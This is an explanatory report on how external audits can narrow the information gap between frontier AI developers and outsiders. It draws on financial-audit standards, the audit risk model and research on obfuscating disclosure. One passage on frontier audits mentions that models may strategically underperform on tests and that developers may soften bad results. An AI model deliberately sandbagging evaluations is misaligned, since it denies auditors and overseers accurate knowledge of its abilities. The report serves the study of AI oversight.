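# Information asymmetry between AI developers and external auditors

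## How an audit narrows the gap between a firm and outsiders

The companies that build the most capable AI systems know far more about those systems than anyone else does. They hold the training data, the code and the results of the tests they ran before release. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a relationship knows relevant things that the other does not. An external auditor is an independent party that checks an organisation's claims and reports to others. When the organisation is an AI company, the auditor has to get much of its evidence from the company itself. Financial auditors have faced the same difficulty for more than a century, and people who want audits of AI developers borrow many of their ideas.

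Information asymmetry comes in two forms. Hidden information is a fact that only one party knows, while hidden action is something one party does that the other cannot observe. A customer who leaves a car at a garage faces both. Only the mechanic knows whether the brakes need replacing (hidden information), and the customer cannot see whether the mechanic fits the new pads listed on the bill (hidden action).

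The same gap exists between the directors who run a company and the shareholders who own it. A manufacturer might list £10 million owed by a distributor as an asset. The directors may know that the distributor is close to bankruptcy and will never pay. They may also have shipped the goods in the last week of the year, with a private promise to take them back in January, to inflate the year's sales. Shareholders see a single figure in the accounts, which would be the same if the debt were sound.

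Hidden information can harm a market even when nobody lies. Buyers who cannot tell careful sellers from careless ones will not pay extra for care, so the careful sellers, whose costs are higher, lose business. Economists call this adverse selection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger in the market for advanced AI, where responsible developers pay for safety work and less cautious ones can make similar claims at lower cost.

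### The auditor starts outside too

An audit adds a third party, the auditor, who examines the accounts the firm prepares. Shareholders, lenders and other users of the report rely on the auditor's conclusions. Section 495 of the United Kingdom's *Companies Act 2006* requires the auditor to report to the company's members, who in most companies are the shareholders, but the auditor works day to day with the company's managers and staff.

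An auditor starts a new engagement as an outsider to the firm. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, describes a "perennial information problem" in which the auditor must obtain information that the auditee (the organisation under audit) controls, and must then verify the auditee's claims. Shareholders can learn no more from an audit than the auditor found out. Most accounting studies measure what investors know, or the fees and hours that auditors charge, because figures on these are available. What the auditor knows is much harder to observe, so a finding about investors is only indirect evidence about auditors.

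The auditor has its own information gap, made up of what it is not shown, what it cannot interpret and what it cannot check. In the manufacturer's case, the directors may hide the letter promising to take the goods back from the auditor. They may show it a valuation of the distributor's debt that rests on a statistical model it cannot follow. Or they may tell it that no such letter exists, when it has no way to check. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. A company that hands over every document it owns solves the first problem, but may make it harder for the auditor to interpret what it sees.

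### What a financial auditor can demand and test

*Companies Act 2006, Section 499* gives a UK auditor the right to access a company's books, accounts and vouchers "at all times", in whatever form the company holds them. The auditor can also require explanations from officers and employees, anyone who holds the records, UK subsidiaries and their staff, and people who held any of these positions at the relevant time. The auditor decides what it needs for its duties, so a director cannot refuse to answer a question by calling it irrelevant. But nobody has to disclose information protected by legal professional privilege.

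Before an audit begins, managers must agree to provide all the relevant information they are aware of, anything further the auditor requests, and unrestricted access to the staff it needs to question. *ISA UK 210* (2016), a standard from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, sets this condition. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 210* (2009), if managers propose terms so narrow that the auditor expects to be unable to give any opinion, it must refuse the job as an audit unless the law obliges it to accept. The promise of access is limited because managers can only agree to hand over what they are aware of.

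Access to records is of little use if the records are wrong. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of public companies. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, requires an auditor that relies on information the company produced to test either the information's accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them. The auditor must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

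Auditors test accuracy and completeness differently. To check that a list of unpaid invoices is accurate, an auditor can pick invoices from the list and trace them back to orders and shipping documents. Testing the entries on a list can't reveal a missing one, so to check that a list of the company's debts is complete, the auditor has to start from another source, for instance payments the company made after the year end, and check whether each one belonged on the list. Auditors often do too little of this kind of testing. In the PCAOB's 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles, 17 per cent of the deficiencies inspectors identified involved insufficient testing of company-produced or other data, or of the controls over it.

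The PCAOB also generally considers evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone, and evidence the auditor obtains directly more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. An auditor cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind. Asking staff questions is never enough by itself to support a conclusion about an important item. Watching staff work, for example while they count stock, provides evidence only about that moment, and staff may work differently because they are being watched.

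Companies also give auditors electronic files received from outsiders, such as customers' purchase orders, and could alter them first. The PCAOB now requires auditors to understand where such a file came from and how the company handled it, and then to test either the file for changes or the controls over it. This requirement applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

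Auditing rules provide for the use of specialists when an auditor lacks the expertise to interpret evidence. For example, a company may rely on an actuary to estimate its pension liabilities, and the auditor may not be able to redo the actuary's work. *AS 1105* still requires the auditor to assess the specialist's skill, determine whether the company could influence the specialist's judgement, and evaluate the data, methods and important assumptions. The more power the company has over the specialist, the more persuasive the auditor's evidence must be. The auditor must also consider whether it needs its own specialist.

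When auditors cannot check something inside the company, they can use confirmation, which means writing to an outsider who knows the answer, such as the bank that holds the cash or the distributor that supposedly owes £10 million. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), the auditor chooses the items to confirm, sends the requests and receives the replies directly, so that nobody at the company can intercept or change them. A form that leaves the amount blank may produce more reliable evidence than one that states the amount and asks for agreement, though fewer people may fill it in. For cash held by third parties and money owed by customers, the auditor should either use confirmation or look directly at records kept by a knowledgeable outsider. The standard makes an exception for customers' debts where experience shows that neither is feasible.

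The reliability of a confirmation depends on who answers it. The distributor in the example agreed to the secret return of the goods and has a reason to keep quiet about it. The PCAOB tells auditors to take into account what they know about a respondent's motives and freedom from bias. When a transaction is risky, it also tells them to consider asking about the terms, including any undisclosed side agreements, as well as the balance.

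Management also has to sign written representations. One states that all financial records and related data have been made available. Under the PCAOB's *AI 28 ARM Amendment* (where "AI" stands for auditing interpretation), no materiality limit applies to this representation, so managers cannot leave records out because the sums are small. The representations are weak evidence about the accounts because they come from management itself, and the PCAOB treats them as a complement to other procedures. But managers who leave something out have to sign a false statement, which probably deters some of them. If management refuses to sign, the auditor cannot give a clean opinion, and the PCAOB's *AS 2805 ARM Amendment* (2017) says the refusal is ordinarily enough reason to give no opinion or resign.

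### When the auditor cannot get what it needs

A restriction that keeps an auditor from gathering evidence it needs is a scope limitation, and the auditor has to report it. An unqualified or "clean" opinion means that the accounts present the company's position fairly in all material respects. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017) allows such an opinion only if the auditor was able to apply every procedure it considered necessary. Otherwise the auditor may give a qualified opinion, which is clean except for the possible effects of a stated matter, or a disclaimer, in which it declines to express an opinion at all. (An adverse opinion is different: the auditor had its evidence and concluded that the accounts are not fair.)

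The auditor decides whether to qualify or disclaim its opinion based on how much the missing procedure mattered and how many items in the accounts it could affect. If the company imposed a significant restriction, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim. The auditor must describe the limitation in its own report rather than rely on a note written by the company. A company can still refuse access, but readers find out that it did, which gives the auditor some leverage even when it can't compel access.

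The PCAOB treats missing evidence as a scope limitation if the evidence exists, or once existed, and a company restriction or record-retention policy kept it from the auditor. Uncertainty about how a pending lawsuit will end is not a scope limitation, because nobody can know the outcome during the audit. The auditor can still give a clean opinion if the available evidence supports management's analysis. An auditor hired to report only on the balance sheet also faces no scope limitation, provided that it can get all the information behind the balance sheet and apply all the procedures it thinks necessary.

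### The audit risk model

Auditors use the audit risk model to decide how much work to do. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) defines its terms:

- Audit risk (AR) is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are materially misstated.
- Inherent risk (IR) is how susceptible an item is to a material misstatement, through error or fraud, before anyone considers the company's controls.
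- Control risk (CR) is the risk that those controls will neither prevent such a misstatement nor detect it in time.
- Detection risk (DR) is the risk that the auditor's own procedures will miss a material misstatement that exists.

The PCAOB describes audit risk only as a "function" of the other risks and gives no formula. TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement*, an article from a US accountants' society, treats inherent and control risk as factors to multiply, and the usual textbook version extends the multiplication to detection risk:

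AR = IR × CR × DR

The percentages are multiplied because a misstatement reaches the reader only if it arises, gets past the company's controls and then gets past the auditor. Each percentage applies to the misstatements that remain after the previous stage.

Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5 per cent, and puts inherent risk at 80 per cent and control risk at 50 per cent. The chance that the accounts contain a material misstatement before the audit is then 40 per cent (0.80 × 0.50). The auditor can tolerate a detection risk of 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or 12.5 per cent, so its procedures may miss one material misstatement in eight. If it finds that it cannot rely on the controls at all, control risk rises to 100 per cent and tolerable detection risk falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.80, or 6.25 per cent. Its procedures may then miss only one in sixteen, so it has to gather more or better evidence.

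Inherent and control risk belong to the company, and the auditor can only assess them. The auditor can reduce detection risk through the kind, timing and amount of its own testing, but a scope limitation restricts that testing. In the earlier case with 50 per cent control risk, if the company forbids any contact with customers and this leaves the auditor with procedures that would miss half of all misstatements, audit risk is 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.50, or 20 per cent, four times the target.

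The percentages are judgements, and two competent auditors could reasonably choose different ones. The risk to a reader who sees a clean opinion can also be higher than 5 per cent. Out of 100 audits like the one in the example, 60 involve sound accounts, the auditor catches a misstatement in 35, and everyone misses one in the remaining 5. If the auditor withholds a clean opinion in the 35, the other 65 receive one, and 5 of those 65, or about 7.7 per cent, are wrong.

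### Audits of frontier AI developers

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the current limit of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the companies that develop it. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks, and a company as a developer if it trains such models from scratch or significantly extends what an existing model can do.

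People in AI use "audit", "evaluation" and "testing" loosely, and Brundage and colleagues give the words fixed meanings. Verification is confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, for example whether a developer used as much computing power in training as it stated. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them, so a test of how well a model can break into computer networks is an evaluation. A frontier AI audit includes both. In it, a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. (The paper also grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence each can provide.)

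By this definition, much good outside testing is not auditing. An outside evaluator may measure a model's hacking ability correctly but learn nothing about how well the company protects the model from theft, or about a more capable model that only the company's staff use. An audit could cover both, because Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions. In accounting terms, an evaluator with a narrow brief and everything the brief requires has a limited objective, which is acceptable. If it has to judge a company's safety claims as a whole but sees only part of the evidence, it has a scope limitation, which its readers need to know about.

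Brundage and colleagues give reasons for needing non-public information that cover all three parts of the auditor's gap. Developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, and they already withhold details of how their models might help someone build chemical or biological weapons. AI systems may come to consist of several models working together on solutions that are hard to understand even for someone who can read the models' written reasoning. Outsiders can rarely check from public documents whether a developer softened or left out bad results. Brundage and colleagues also expect it to become more likely that a model will strategically perform below its real ability, a problem that auditors of financial ledgers don't face.

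AI developers themselves don't know some of what an auditor wants to find out. Brundage and colleagues give developers' limited ability to understand and anticipate the risks of their own systems as one reason for outside review. This shared ignorance is not information asymmetry, and giving auditors more access will not fix it, though new tests might. An auditor's report should distinguish what only the developer knows from what neither side knows, because readers should worry about them in different ways.

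Some of a financial auditor's tools are easier to apply to AI developers than others. A right to records could be written into law or, as now happens with outside evaluators of AI, into a contract that the developer negotiates. Tests of accuracy and completeness make as much sense for a table of safety results as for a list of invoices. Confirmation from third parties is the hardest to apply. A bank keeps its own record of a company's cash, and a cloud provider could perhaps confirm how much computing power it supplied to a developer, but the developer will usually hold the only record of how a model behaved in an internal test.

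## When complex disclosure informs and when it obscures

Managers' written accounts of losses, plans, contracts and other matters make up roughly 80 per cent of the content of annual reports, according to *Strategic complexity in disclosure* (Aghamolla and Smith, 2022). Much of this writing is hard to read. The business may be too complicated to describe plainly without leaving out things that matter, or the managers may want readers to miss something.

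Suppose the manufacturer with the doubtful £10 million debt writes two dense pages on how it values money owed by distributors. The pages may explain exactly how it estimated its losses, or they may distract readers from the fact that one distributor is close to bankruptcy. Expertise helps a reader understand an honest technical explanation, but it helps much less if the pages omit the important fact.

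### The Fog index

To study this across thousands of reports, researchers need a measure that a computer can calculate. In accounting they have relied mainly on the Fog index, a readability score that Robert Gunning published in 1952. Efretuei and Hussainey (2023), in *The Fog index in accounting research*, reviewed 126 articles on it and give the formula:

Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of complex words)

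A complex word has three or more syllables. According to *Text analysis in financial disclosures* (2021), the score represents the years of education someone needs to understand a text on first reading, so a score of 16 corresponds to a college degree.

A 100-word passage with 5 sentences and 10 complex words averages 20 words per sentence and has 10 per cent complex words, so it scores 0.4 × (20 + 10), or 12. A 100-word passage with 4 sentences and 25 complex words scores 0.4 × (25 + 25), or 20, so reading it would require four years of study beyond a first degree.

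The formula uses only the length of sentences and words, not a manager's reasons for writing long ones, so the manufacturer's honest explanation and its evasive one could both score 20. Honest and evasive system cards, the documents AI developers publish with their models to report tests, risks and safeguards, could also score the same.

The Fog index can also misjudge difficulty. It counts "company" and "customer" as complex words but not "lien" or "swap." *In Search of Meaning* (2019) describes a refinement called the Bog index, which judges words by familiarity, and cites evidence that it outperforms both Fog and cruder measures such as file size. But the Bog index doesn't show why a manager chose an unfamiliar word.

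Many early researchers assumed that managers wrote complex reports to hide poor results. In 2008 Feng Li found that companies whose annual reports scored higher on the Fog index had lower earnings, and took this as a sign that managers were doing so. Robert Bloomfield objected that year that bad news may simply be harder to describe. A company that has lost money may have to explain factory closures, write-downs and new borrowing, while a profitable one can say that sales went up. Efretuei and Hussainey reviewed the later research and still regard separating the complexity of a firm's business from obfuscation as the challenge in using the index.

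### Separating information from obfuscation

*Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures* (Bushee, Gow and Taylor, 2018) uses earnings calls to estimate how much of the complexity in managers' language informs and how much obscures. On these quarterly calls, a listed company's managers give a prepared presentation and then answer questions from securities analysts, who forecast companies' profits for investors. The analysts are discussing the same business as the managers but have little reason to confuse anyone, so the complexity of their language can serve as a benchmark for how much complexity the subject requires.

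The benchmark comes from a regression, a statistical method for predicting one quantity from others. Bushee and Huang (2024), in *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, later used the same approach, and their working paper sets out the equation, which in simplified form is:

Manager's Fog = constant + β × analysts' Fog + effects of business complexity + residual

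Here β is the weight the regression gives to the analysts' language. The measures of business complexity include the company's size, debt, acquisitions, research spending and restructuring charges. A manager's predicted Fog score is the information component, and the residual, the actual score minus the predicted one, is the obfuscation component. If a manager's answers score 15 and the regression predicts 13, the method treats 13 as information and 2 as obfuscation. The residual is negative when a manager speaks more plainly than predicted.

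Bushee and colleagues then compared both components with information asymmetry among investors, which they measured by illiquidity. A share is illiquid when a small amount of trading moves its price a lot. People who suspect that others know more than they do are reluctant to trade, so the few trades that happen move the price more.

The sample covered 60,172 calls between 2002 and 2011. When complexity was measured by total Fog, more complex presentations were associated with more information asymmetry, but more complex answers with less. Splitting Fog into information and obfuscation components resolved this inconsistency. In both parts of the call, a larger information component was associated with less asymmetry and a larger obfuscation component with more. Arnold (2018), in a digest also titled *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, reports median values indicating that obfuscation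 reduces liquidity by as much as 12 per cent. He gives no matching figure for the information component.

The opposite results are good evidence that the two components measure different things. If either had contained much of the other, their results would have been more alike. The results also held when Bushee and colleagues controlled for jargon, tone and the length of the call, when they compared the same manager's calls over time, and in placebo tests, one of which substituted language from another company's call. But the residual contains everything the regression fails to predict, including clumsy explanations and technical problems that no analyst knew enough to ask about. Such errors matter less in an average over 60,000 calls than in a single call, where a high residual doesn't show that the manager was hiding anything.

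Bushee and Huang studied whether analysts and investors could tell informative complexity from obfuscation in 29,664 calls between 2006 and 2016. Informative complexity tended to precede higher earnings growth in the next year, and obfuscation lower growth. Analysts revised their forecasts in the right direction in both cases. Investors marked shares down within days of an obfuscated call, but responded to informative complexity only later, when analysts' reports started to appear. Bushee and Huang think analysts have the advantage because they ask the questions and can judge on the spot whether a manager is trying to explain. Yet analysts' forecasts were also less accurate after more obfuscated calls, so they could apparently tell that something was wrong but not what it was.

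Unlike analysts and investors, auditors have the right to see records and demand answers, so the effect of complex clients on auditors' hours and fees requires separate evidence.

Plainer language isn't always a sign of openness. *Financial statement comparability and managers' linguistic choices in conference calls* (2023) examined 15,113 calls from 2002 to 2017. Managers whose accounts were easier to compare with those of other companies gave presentations with lower Fog scores, which indicate simpler language. The researchers split the scores into information and obfuscation components, and found that the first was lower while the second was unchanged. The researchers' interpretation is that managers explained less because comparable accounts already gave investors a good deal of information, and what was still private was more valuable to keep.

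### The costs of using a public disclosure

Readers have to spend time and money even on an honest disclosure. *Disclosure Processing Costs, Investors' Information Choice, and Equity Market Outcomes* (Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic, 2019) distinguishes three steps that take this time and money: learning that a disclosure exists (awareness), obtaining the report and extracting the item (acquisition), and working out what it means for the value of the firm (integration).

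If the manufacturer mentions the distributor's right to return goods in a note on page 140 of its annual report, a shareholder has to know the note exists, find it, pull out the figures, and estimate how much of last year's sales could be reversed. Difficult language mainly makes the estimate harder. A very long report also makes the note harder to find.

Investors will study disclosures only if they expect to profit from it. Blankespoor and colleagues draw on an older argument by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. If share prices reflected every disclosure immediately, nobody could profit from studying disclosures, so nobody would do the work that gets the information into prices. Prices therefore have to lag somewhat behind public information.

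Blankespoor and colleagues looked at days when many companies announce earnings at once, leaving readers less time for each, and found evidence that processing disclosures is difficult even for sophisticated participants. Their review covers investors in US shares, and they warn that researchers struggle to separate this difficulty from the complexity of the underlying transactions. They also find that managers sometimes make disclosures easier to use and sometimes exploit the difficulty.

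Using complex disclosure to obscure information can partly backfire, because readers who find a text difficult may look elsewhere. In an experiment with 203 people by Scott Asay, Brooke Elliott and Kristina Rennekamp, less readable disclosures led participants to rely more on information from outside the company (American Accounting Association, 2017). The researchers also warned that readers may trust a clear disclosure too much and neglect other sources. Auditors' preference for independent evidence partly protects them from this.

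### When managers choose complexity

Aghamolla and Smith built a mathematical model of how a manager decides what to write. The manager learns some news about the firm's value and has to disclose it, but she chooses the form only after she has seen the news. She has three options:

- A simple disclosure, which every investor understands but which leaves out detail.
- A complex informative disclosure, which is more precise but which only sophisticated investors understand.
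- An obfuscated disclosure, which is also complex but contains little useful information.

All investors can see whether a disclosure is complex. Only the sophisticated ones can tell whether there is anything behind the complexity.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a manager is choosing between three kinds of disclosure, and 70 per cent of investors are sophisticated. A simple disclosure conveys half of the news to everyone. A complex but informative one conveys all of it to the sophisticated investors and none to the rest. An obfuscated one conveys a tenth of it, and only to the sophisticated investors. On average, investors learn 50 per cent of the news from the simple disclosure, 70 per cent from the complex informative one and 7 per cent from the obfuscated one.

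A manager with very good news writes a complex, informative disclosure because she wants the share price to reflect as much of the news as possible. If her news is very bad, she uses complexity to obscure it so that the price reflects as little of it as possible. If her news is moderately bad, obfuscation would hide most of it, but sophisticated investors would notice and suspect something worse than the truth, because managers with terrible news also obfuscate. She does better to report the news simply. Complexity therefore follows a U-shaped curve, high for very good and very bad news and low in between.

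This result depends on who is reading. If only 40 per cent of investors in the example were sophisticated, the average investor would learn more from the simple version (50 per cent) than from the complex informative one (40 per cent). Aghamolla and Smith focus on cases where the complex informative version conveys more on average, either because many readers are experts or because simplifying loses a lot of information.

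Even then, investors can't treat complexity as bad news in itself. In one of the model's equilibria, or stable patterns of behaviour, managers report moderately bad news simply, and share prices on average fall after simple disclosures and rise after complex ones. A second equilibrium also exists when simple disclosure is almost as informative as the informative kind of complex disclosure. In that equilibrium, managers use simple disclosure for news that is moderately good on average, and prices tend to fall after complex disclosures.

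Aghamolla and Smith tested the prediction on US companies' quarterly reports from 1994 to 2019. They sorted the reports into ten groups by how the share price moved around the earnings announcement, and found that reports were more complex in the groups with the best and worst news. The pattern was stronger in companies with high institutional ownership, whose investors are more likely to be experts. But the groups' average Fog scores differ by only about 0.15 points, equivalent to adding less than half a word to each sentence. The result is useful evidence of how managers behave in general, but the difference is too small to help judge a single report.

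### Long-run effects and missing numbers

Readers may get more out of a complex report if they have longer to study it. *The long-term consequences of disclosure complexity on a firm's information environment*, a University of Alabama dissertation, examined companies' later earnings announcements, whereas most earlier research had examined the reaction when a report came out. Investors in companies with complex annual reports disagreed less at those later dates, and there was less information asymmetry. The dissertation concludes that complexity can reduce asymmetry, contrary to regulators' concerns.

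This need not conflict with what Bushee and colleagues found about obfuscation, because they measured information asymmetry around the time of the call. A detailed report could confuse people in the week it appears and leave them better informed a year later. The result could also come from analysts' work, since an earlier study by Reuven Lehavy and colleagues found that more analysts follow companies with less readable reports. If readers need months to absorb a complex report, an auditor who has only a few weeks will benefit less.

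Siano and Wysocki (2019), in *The Primacy of Numbers in Financial and Accounting Disclosures*, make a more basic objection. Researchers usually ignore or delete the numbers in a report before they analyse its language, yet numbers affect the words around them. Compare two ways of reporting the same bad year:

- "Sales fell 12 per cent to £88 million."
- "Challenging conditions adversely affected distribution revenues."

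Every word in the second sentence has at least three syllables, and it tells the reader much less.

Siano and Wysocki tested whether this link exists when nobody has results to hide by analysing *Wall Street Journal* articles that were not mainly about company earnings. Articles with more numbers used simpler language, and the link held even within individual sentences. The same link appeared in the sections of annual and quarterly reports where managers discuss their results. The prevalence of numbers largely explained two well-known findings: Li's result that more profitable companies write more readable reports, and the result about analysts that might have helped to explain the Alabama dissertation.

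So some of what researchers called readability may have been the presence or absence of figures. Managers could still be hiding poor results by leaving out bad figures. Siano and Wysocki acknowledge that they found associations and cannot say whether numbers cause simpler writing or whether both follow from what managers want to achieve. The two findings they re-examined also concern overall readability, so it is unclear how well the split between information and obfuscation would hold up under the same test. Someone checking a company's report can act on a missing figure more easily than on a high Fog score, because they can ask for the figure.

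### When silence counts against a firm

Managers can also say nothing. If disclosure is free and readers can verify it, silence should count against a company. Suppose five companies are worth £10 million, £20 million, £30 million, £40 million and £50 million, and buyers cannot tell them apart. If all five stay silent, buyers will value each at the average, £30 million. The companies worth £40 million and £50 million then gain by proving their value. The remaining three are worth £20 million on average, so the £30 million company discloses too. The last two average £15 million, so the £20 million company also has a reason to disclose. Only the £10 million company is still silent, and buyers can work out what it is worth. Economists call this unravelling.

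The process stops early when disclosure is expensive. Suppose that proving its value costs a company £12 million. The companies worth £40 million and £50 million still disclose. The one worth £30 million would be left with £18 million if it disclosed, so it stays silent and buyers value it at £20 million, the average of the three silent companies. Buyers can no longer assume that a silent company is the worst one.

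Robert Verrecchia argued in 1983 that disclosure has costs. *Financial statement comparability and managers' linguistic choices in conference calls* summarises these costs, which include the expense of preparing information and the damage it can do in the wrong hands. In Verrecchia's example, the chairman of Chrysler announced that the car maker's fortunes had improved, and the labour unions then made fewer concessions. For AI developers that withhold details about biological weapons, disclosure also carries a risk to public safety.

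Some managers may refuse to answer questions on earnings calls because they have bad results to hide, and others because they are protecting valuable information. Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2023) found evidence of both in *Non-answers during Conference Calls*. Managers were more likely to avoid questions about performance, though less so when the news was favourable. They also tended to avoid questions about proprietary information, especially when competition was intense. An analyst who gets no answer can't easily tell which reason applies.

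A similar uncertainty lets managers obfuscate in Aghamolla and Smith's model. If every manager could choose freely how to write, readers could infer the news from that choice and the model would unravel. Aghamolla and Smith therefore assume that some managers have no choice, for example because regulation dictates how they must report a transaction. Readers then can't be sure that a badly written text was meant to be bad.

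Unravelling also requires that readers can check what a company tells them. Otherwise the £10 million company can claim to be worth £50 million, and honest companies gain little by disclosing their value. An audit can provide that check. It can also make disclosure less risky, because a company can show a trade secret to an auditor bound by confidentiality without revealing it to competitors. Fear of competition is therefore a weaker reason to refuse an auditor than to refuse an analyst.

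## How auditors respond to clients that are hard to understand

An auditor who can't follow a client's accounts can demand more records and explanations or bring in a specialist. This takes time that the client usually has to pay for, so researchers have looked for signs of extra work in the audits of companies that are hard to understand.

### What researchers can observe

Researchers can't observe what an auditor knows, so they rely on what companies publish, such as the audit fee, the date the auditor signed, changes of auditor and later corrections to the accounts.

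If the audit fee of the manufacturer with the doubtful £10 million debt rises from £100,000 to £120,000, the fee alone doesn't show why. The auditor may have struggled to value the debt and worked 1,200 hours instead of 1,000, at the same £100 an hour. Or it may have understood the debt perfectly, worked the usual 1,000 hours and charged £120 an hour because it feared that shareholders would sue.

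Figures on hours would distinguish the two cases, but few countries publish them. *Increasing Audit Effort through the Public Disclosure of Audit Hours* describes the annual reports of South Korean companies as a rare source. Researchers have linked unusually high fees to poor accounting, which might suggest that companies pay auditors to overlook problems, but Lee and Choi found in *Abnormal audit fees and accounting quality* that the link disappeared in Korean data once they took hours into account. Hours measure only work, however, and an auditor who spends 200 hours on a complicated contract may or may not end up understanding it.

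The other measures are ambiguous too. A long delay between the end of the financial year and the auditor's signature may mean that the auditor needed more time, or that the client was slow to supply records. An auditor may leave because it finds the client too risky, or because the client wants a different one. The official reason for the departure may not settle which, since an audit firm that expects dismissal can resign first.

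A restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, comes closest to showing what an auditor missed, but it covers only errors that someone later finds. *On Controlling for Misstatement Risk* explains that the timing of discovery can also mislead researchers. Suppose a company overstates its inventory in 2019 and 2020, and the auditor discovers this in 2021. The extra work raises the 2021 fee, and that year's accounts are correct. A researcher comparing the three years would see the highest fee in the year without an error and might conclude that the company had paid for a more careful audit from the start.

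### Readability and audit work

*Annual Report Readability and Corporate Audit Outcomes*, a working paper, covers 49,649 firm-years (each is one company in one year) from non-financial US companies between 1999 and 2010. The researchers measured readability mainly by the annual report's file size, and also by its word count and Fog index. They compared each report with the following year's audit, allowing for the company's size, debt, profits, foreign operations, mergers and other features.

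Companies at the 75th percentile of file size had files about 2.2 times as large as those of companies at the 25th, and paid about 19 per cent more for their audits, or $76,000 on the sample's median fee of roughly $400,000. The link with delay was much weaker. An increase of one standard deviation in file size was associated with 13.5 per cent higher fees but only a 3 per cent longer delay, which is about two days on the average of 68.

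The Fog index gave even weaker results. In the main tests it had no statistically significant link with delay or changes of auditor. It did predict higher fees, but the regression implies that fees were only about 1.6 per cent higher at the 75th percentile of the index than at the 25th. Fees seem to depend much more on how much a company has to report than on how long its words and sentences are.

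In the same study, among 14,445 firm-years in which the company was losing money or cash, auditors of companies with less readable reports were more likely to warn for the first time that the company might not survive. This could mean that auditors become more cautious when they are unsure, or that struggling companies have more to explain.

The annual report is an indirect guide to the material auditors have to understand, because they work mainly from the client's records and much of the report lies outside the accounts they audit. They have to read those parts and look for inconsistencies, but don't have to verify them. The footnotes, however, are part of the audited accounts. *Financial Statement Footnote Readability and Corporate Audit Outcomes* (2019) links less readable footnotes to higher fees, longer delays and more first-time warnings that the client may not survive. It also links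 them to more misstatements and more lawsuits over accounting.

Auditors may also leave readers to deal with some of the difficulty. Using US data, Blanco, Coram and colleagues (2021) found in *How do auditors respond to low annual report readability?* that less readable annual reports went with higher fees and longer delays, and that auditors of such reports were more likely to add explanatory language to a clean opinion. Some of this language is useful to investors. According to UT News' *Investors May Be Missing Hidden Warnings in Audit Reports* (2015), companies were most likely to restate their accounts when the added language concerned subjects such as mergers, estimates and deals with related parties.

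In *Audit pricing of hard-to-read annual reports*, Cho, Hyeon and colleagues (2022) found that listed Korean companies with less readable reports had higher audit fees and more audit hours, but no higher hourly rate. In the manufacturer's case, this would mean 1,200 hours at £100 rather than 1,000 hours at £120. The auditors apparently charged for more work rather than adding a premium for risk.

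Auditors also seem to do more of this work at the client's premises. *The Effect of Annual Report Readability on the Ratio of Resident Auditors in External Audits* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2026) covers listed Korean companies from 2014 to 2021. Companies with less readable reports had a larger share of audit staff stationed on site, where it is presumably easier to question the people who keep the records. The pattern was the same before and during the COVID-19 pandemic.

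Recent Korean figures need some care because some of the audit hours reflect regulation and not an auditor's own judgement about a client. Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Audit Hours and Fees, Quality Improvement* reports that hours and fees both increased after the country introduced a system of standard audit hours.

### Counting the items a company reports

File size and Fog scores depend partly on how a company writes. *Measuring Accounting Reporting Complexity with XBRL* (Hoitash and Hoitash, 2018) introduced a measure that depends much less on style. XBRL is a format in which companies tag each item in a financial report so that software can read it. The measure counts the tagged monetary items in a company's annual accounts (XBRL International, *The Very Definition of Financial Complexity*, 2017).

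A shop that owns its stock and rents its building needs relatively few tags. If it buys a foreign competitor, issues convertible bonds and sets up a pension scheme, it has to report many new items, each with its own accounting rules. Rewriting the accounts in plain English would improve their readability score but barely change the number of tags. The reasoning behind the measure is that someone who has more rules to apply is less likely to understand them all and more likely to make a mistake.

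In an early version of the research, Hoitash and Hoitash counted standard tags separately from custom ones, which companies create when no standard tag fits. According to FEI Daily's *Measuring Accounting Disclosure Complexity XBRL*, healthcare companies used an average of 204 standard and 51 custom tags, and wholesalers and retailers used 228 and 48. The article describes both industries as less complex. Companies with higher counts were more likely to restate their accounts and to disclose serious weaknesses in their financial controls, and they paid higher audit fees. In the later sample, which covered filings from 2011 to 2014, companies with higher counts also had longer audit delays, according to *Firm Complexity*, a set of online research notes.

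According to Compliance Week, Hoitash and Hoitash conceded that a count could also be high because companies were still learning to use the tags, or because gaps in the official list could force them to invent their own. The two researchers argued that if the count were merely noise, its links with errors and control weaknesses would be hard to explain.

The systems that produce a client's accounts can be complex too. Sigler, Choudhary and Ramadas, in *The Implications of IT Environment on the Audit and Financial Reporting Quality*, scored the complexity of clients' financial IT on an 18-point scale. Each extra point was associated with 6 per cent more hours of IT audit work, and a deficiency in the client's IT controls with 70 per cent more. That is about the same increase as for nine extra points of complexity, if the 6 per cent compounds. The audit risk model predicts this kind of response.

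### Experience and expertise

The extra work falls as auditors get to know a client. Cho and colleagues found that the links between readability, hours and fees were strongest in an auditor's first engagement and weakened the longer the auditor stayed. In the first year, auditors probably have to learn things that they can later look up in their files, although auditors who know a client may also have stopped asking some questions. If the pattern holds for AI developers, their first audits will need more hours than later ones.

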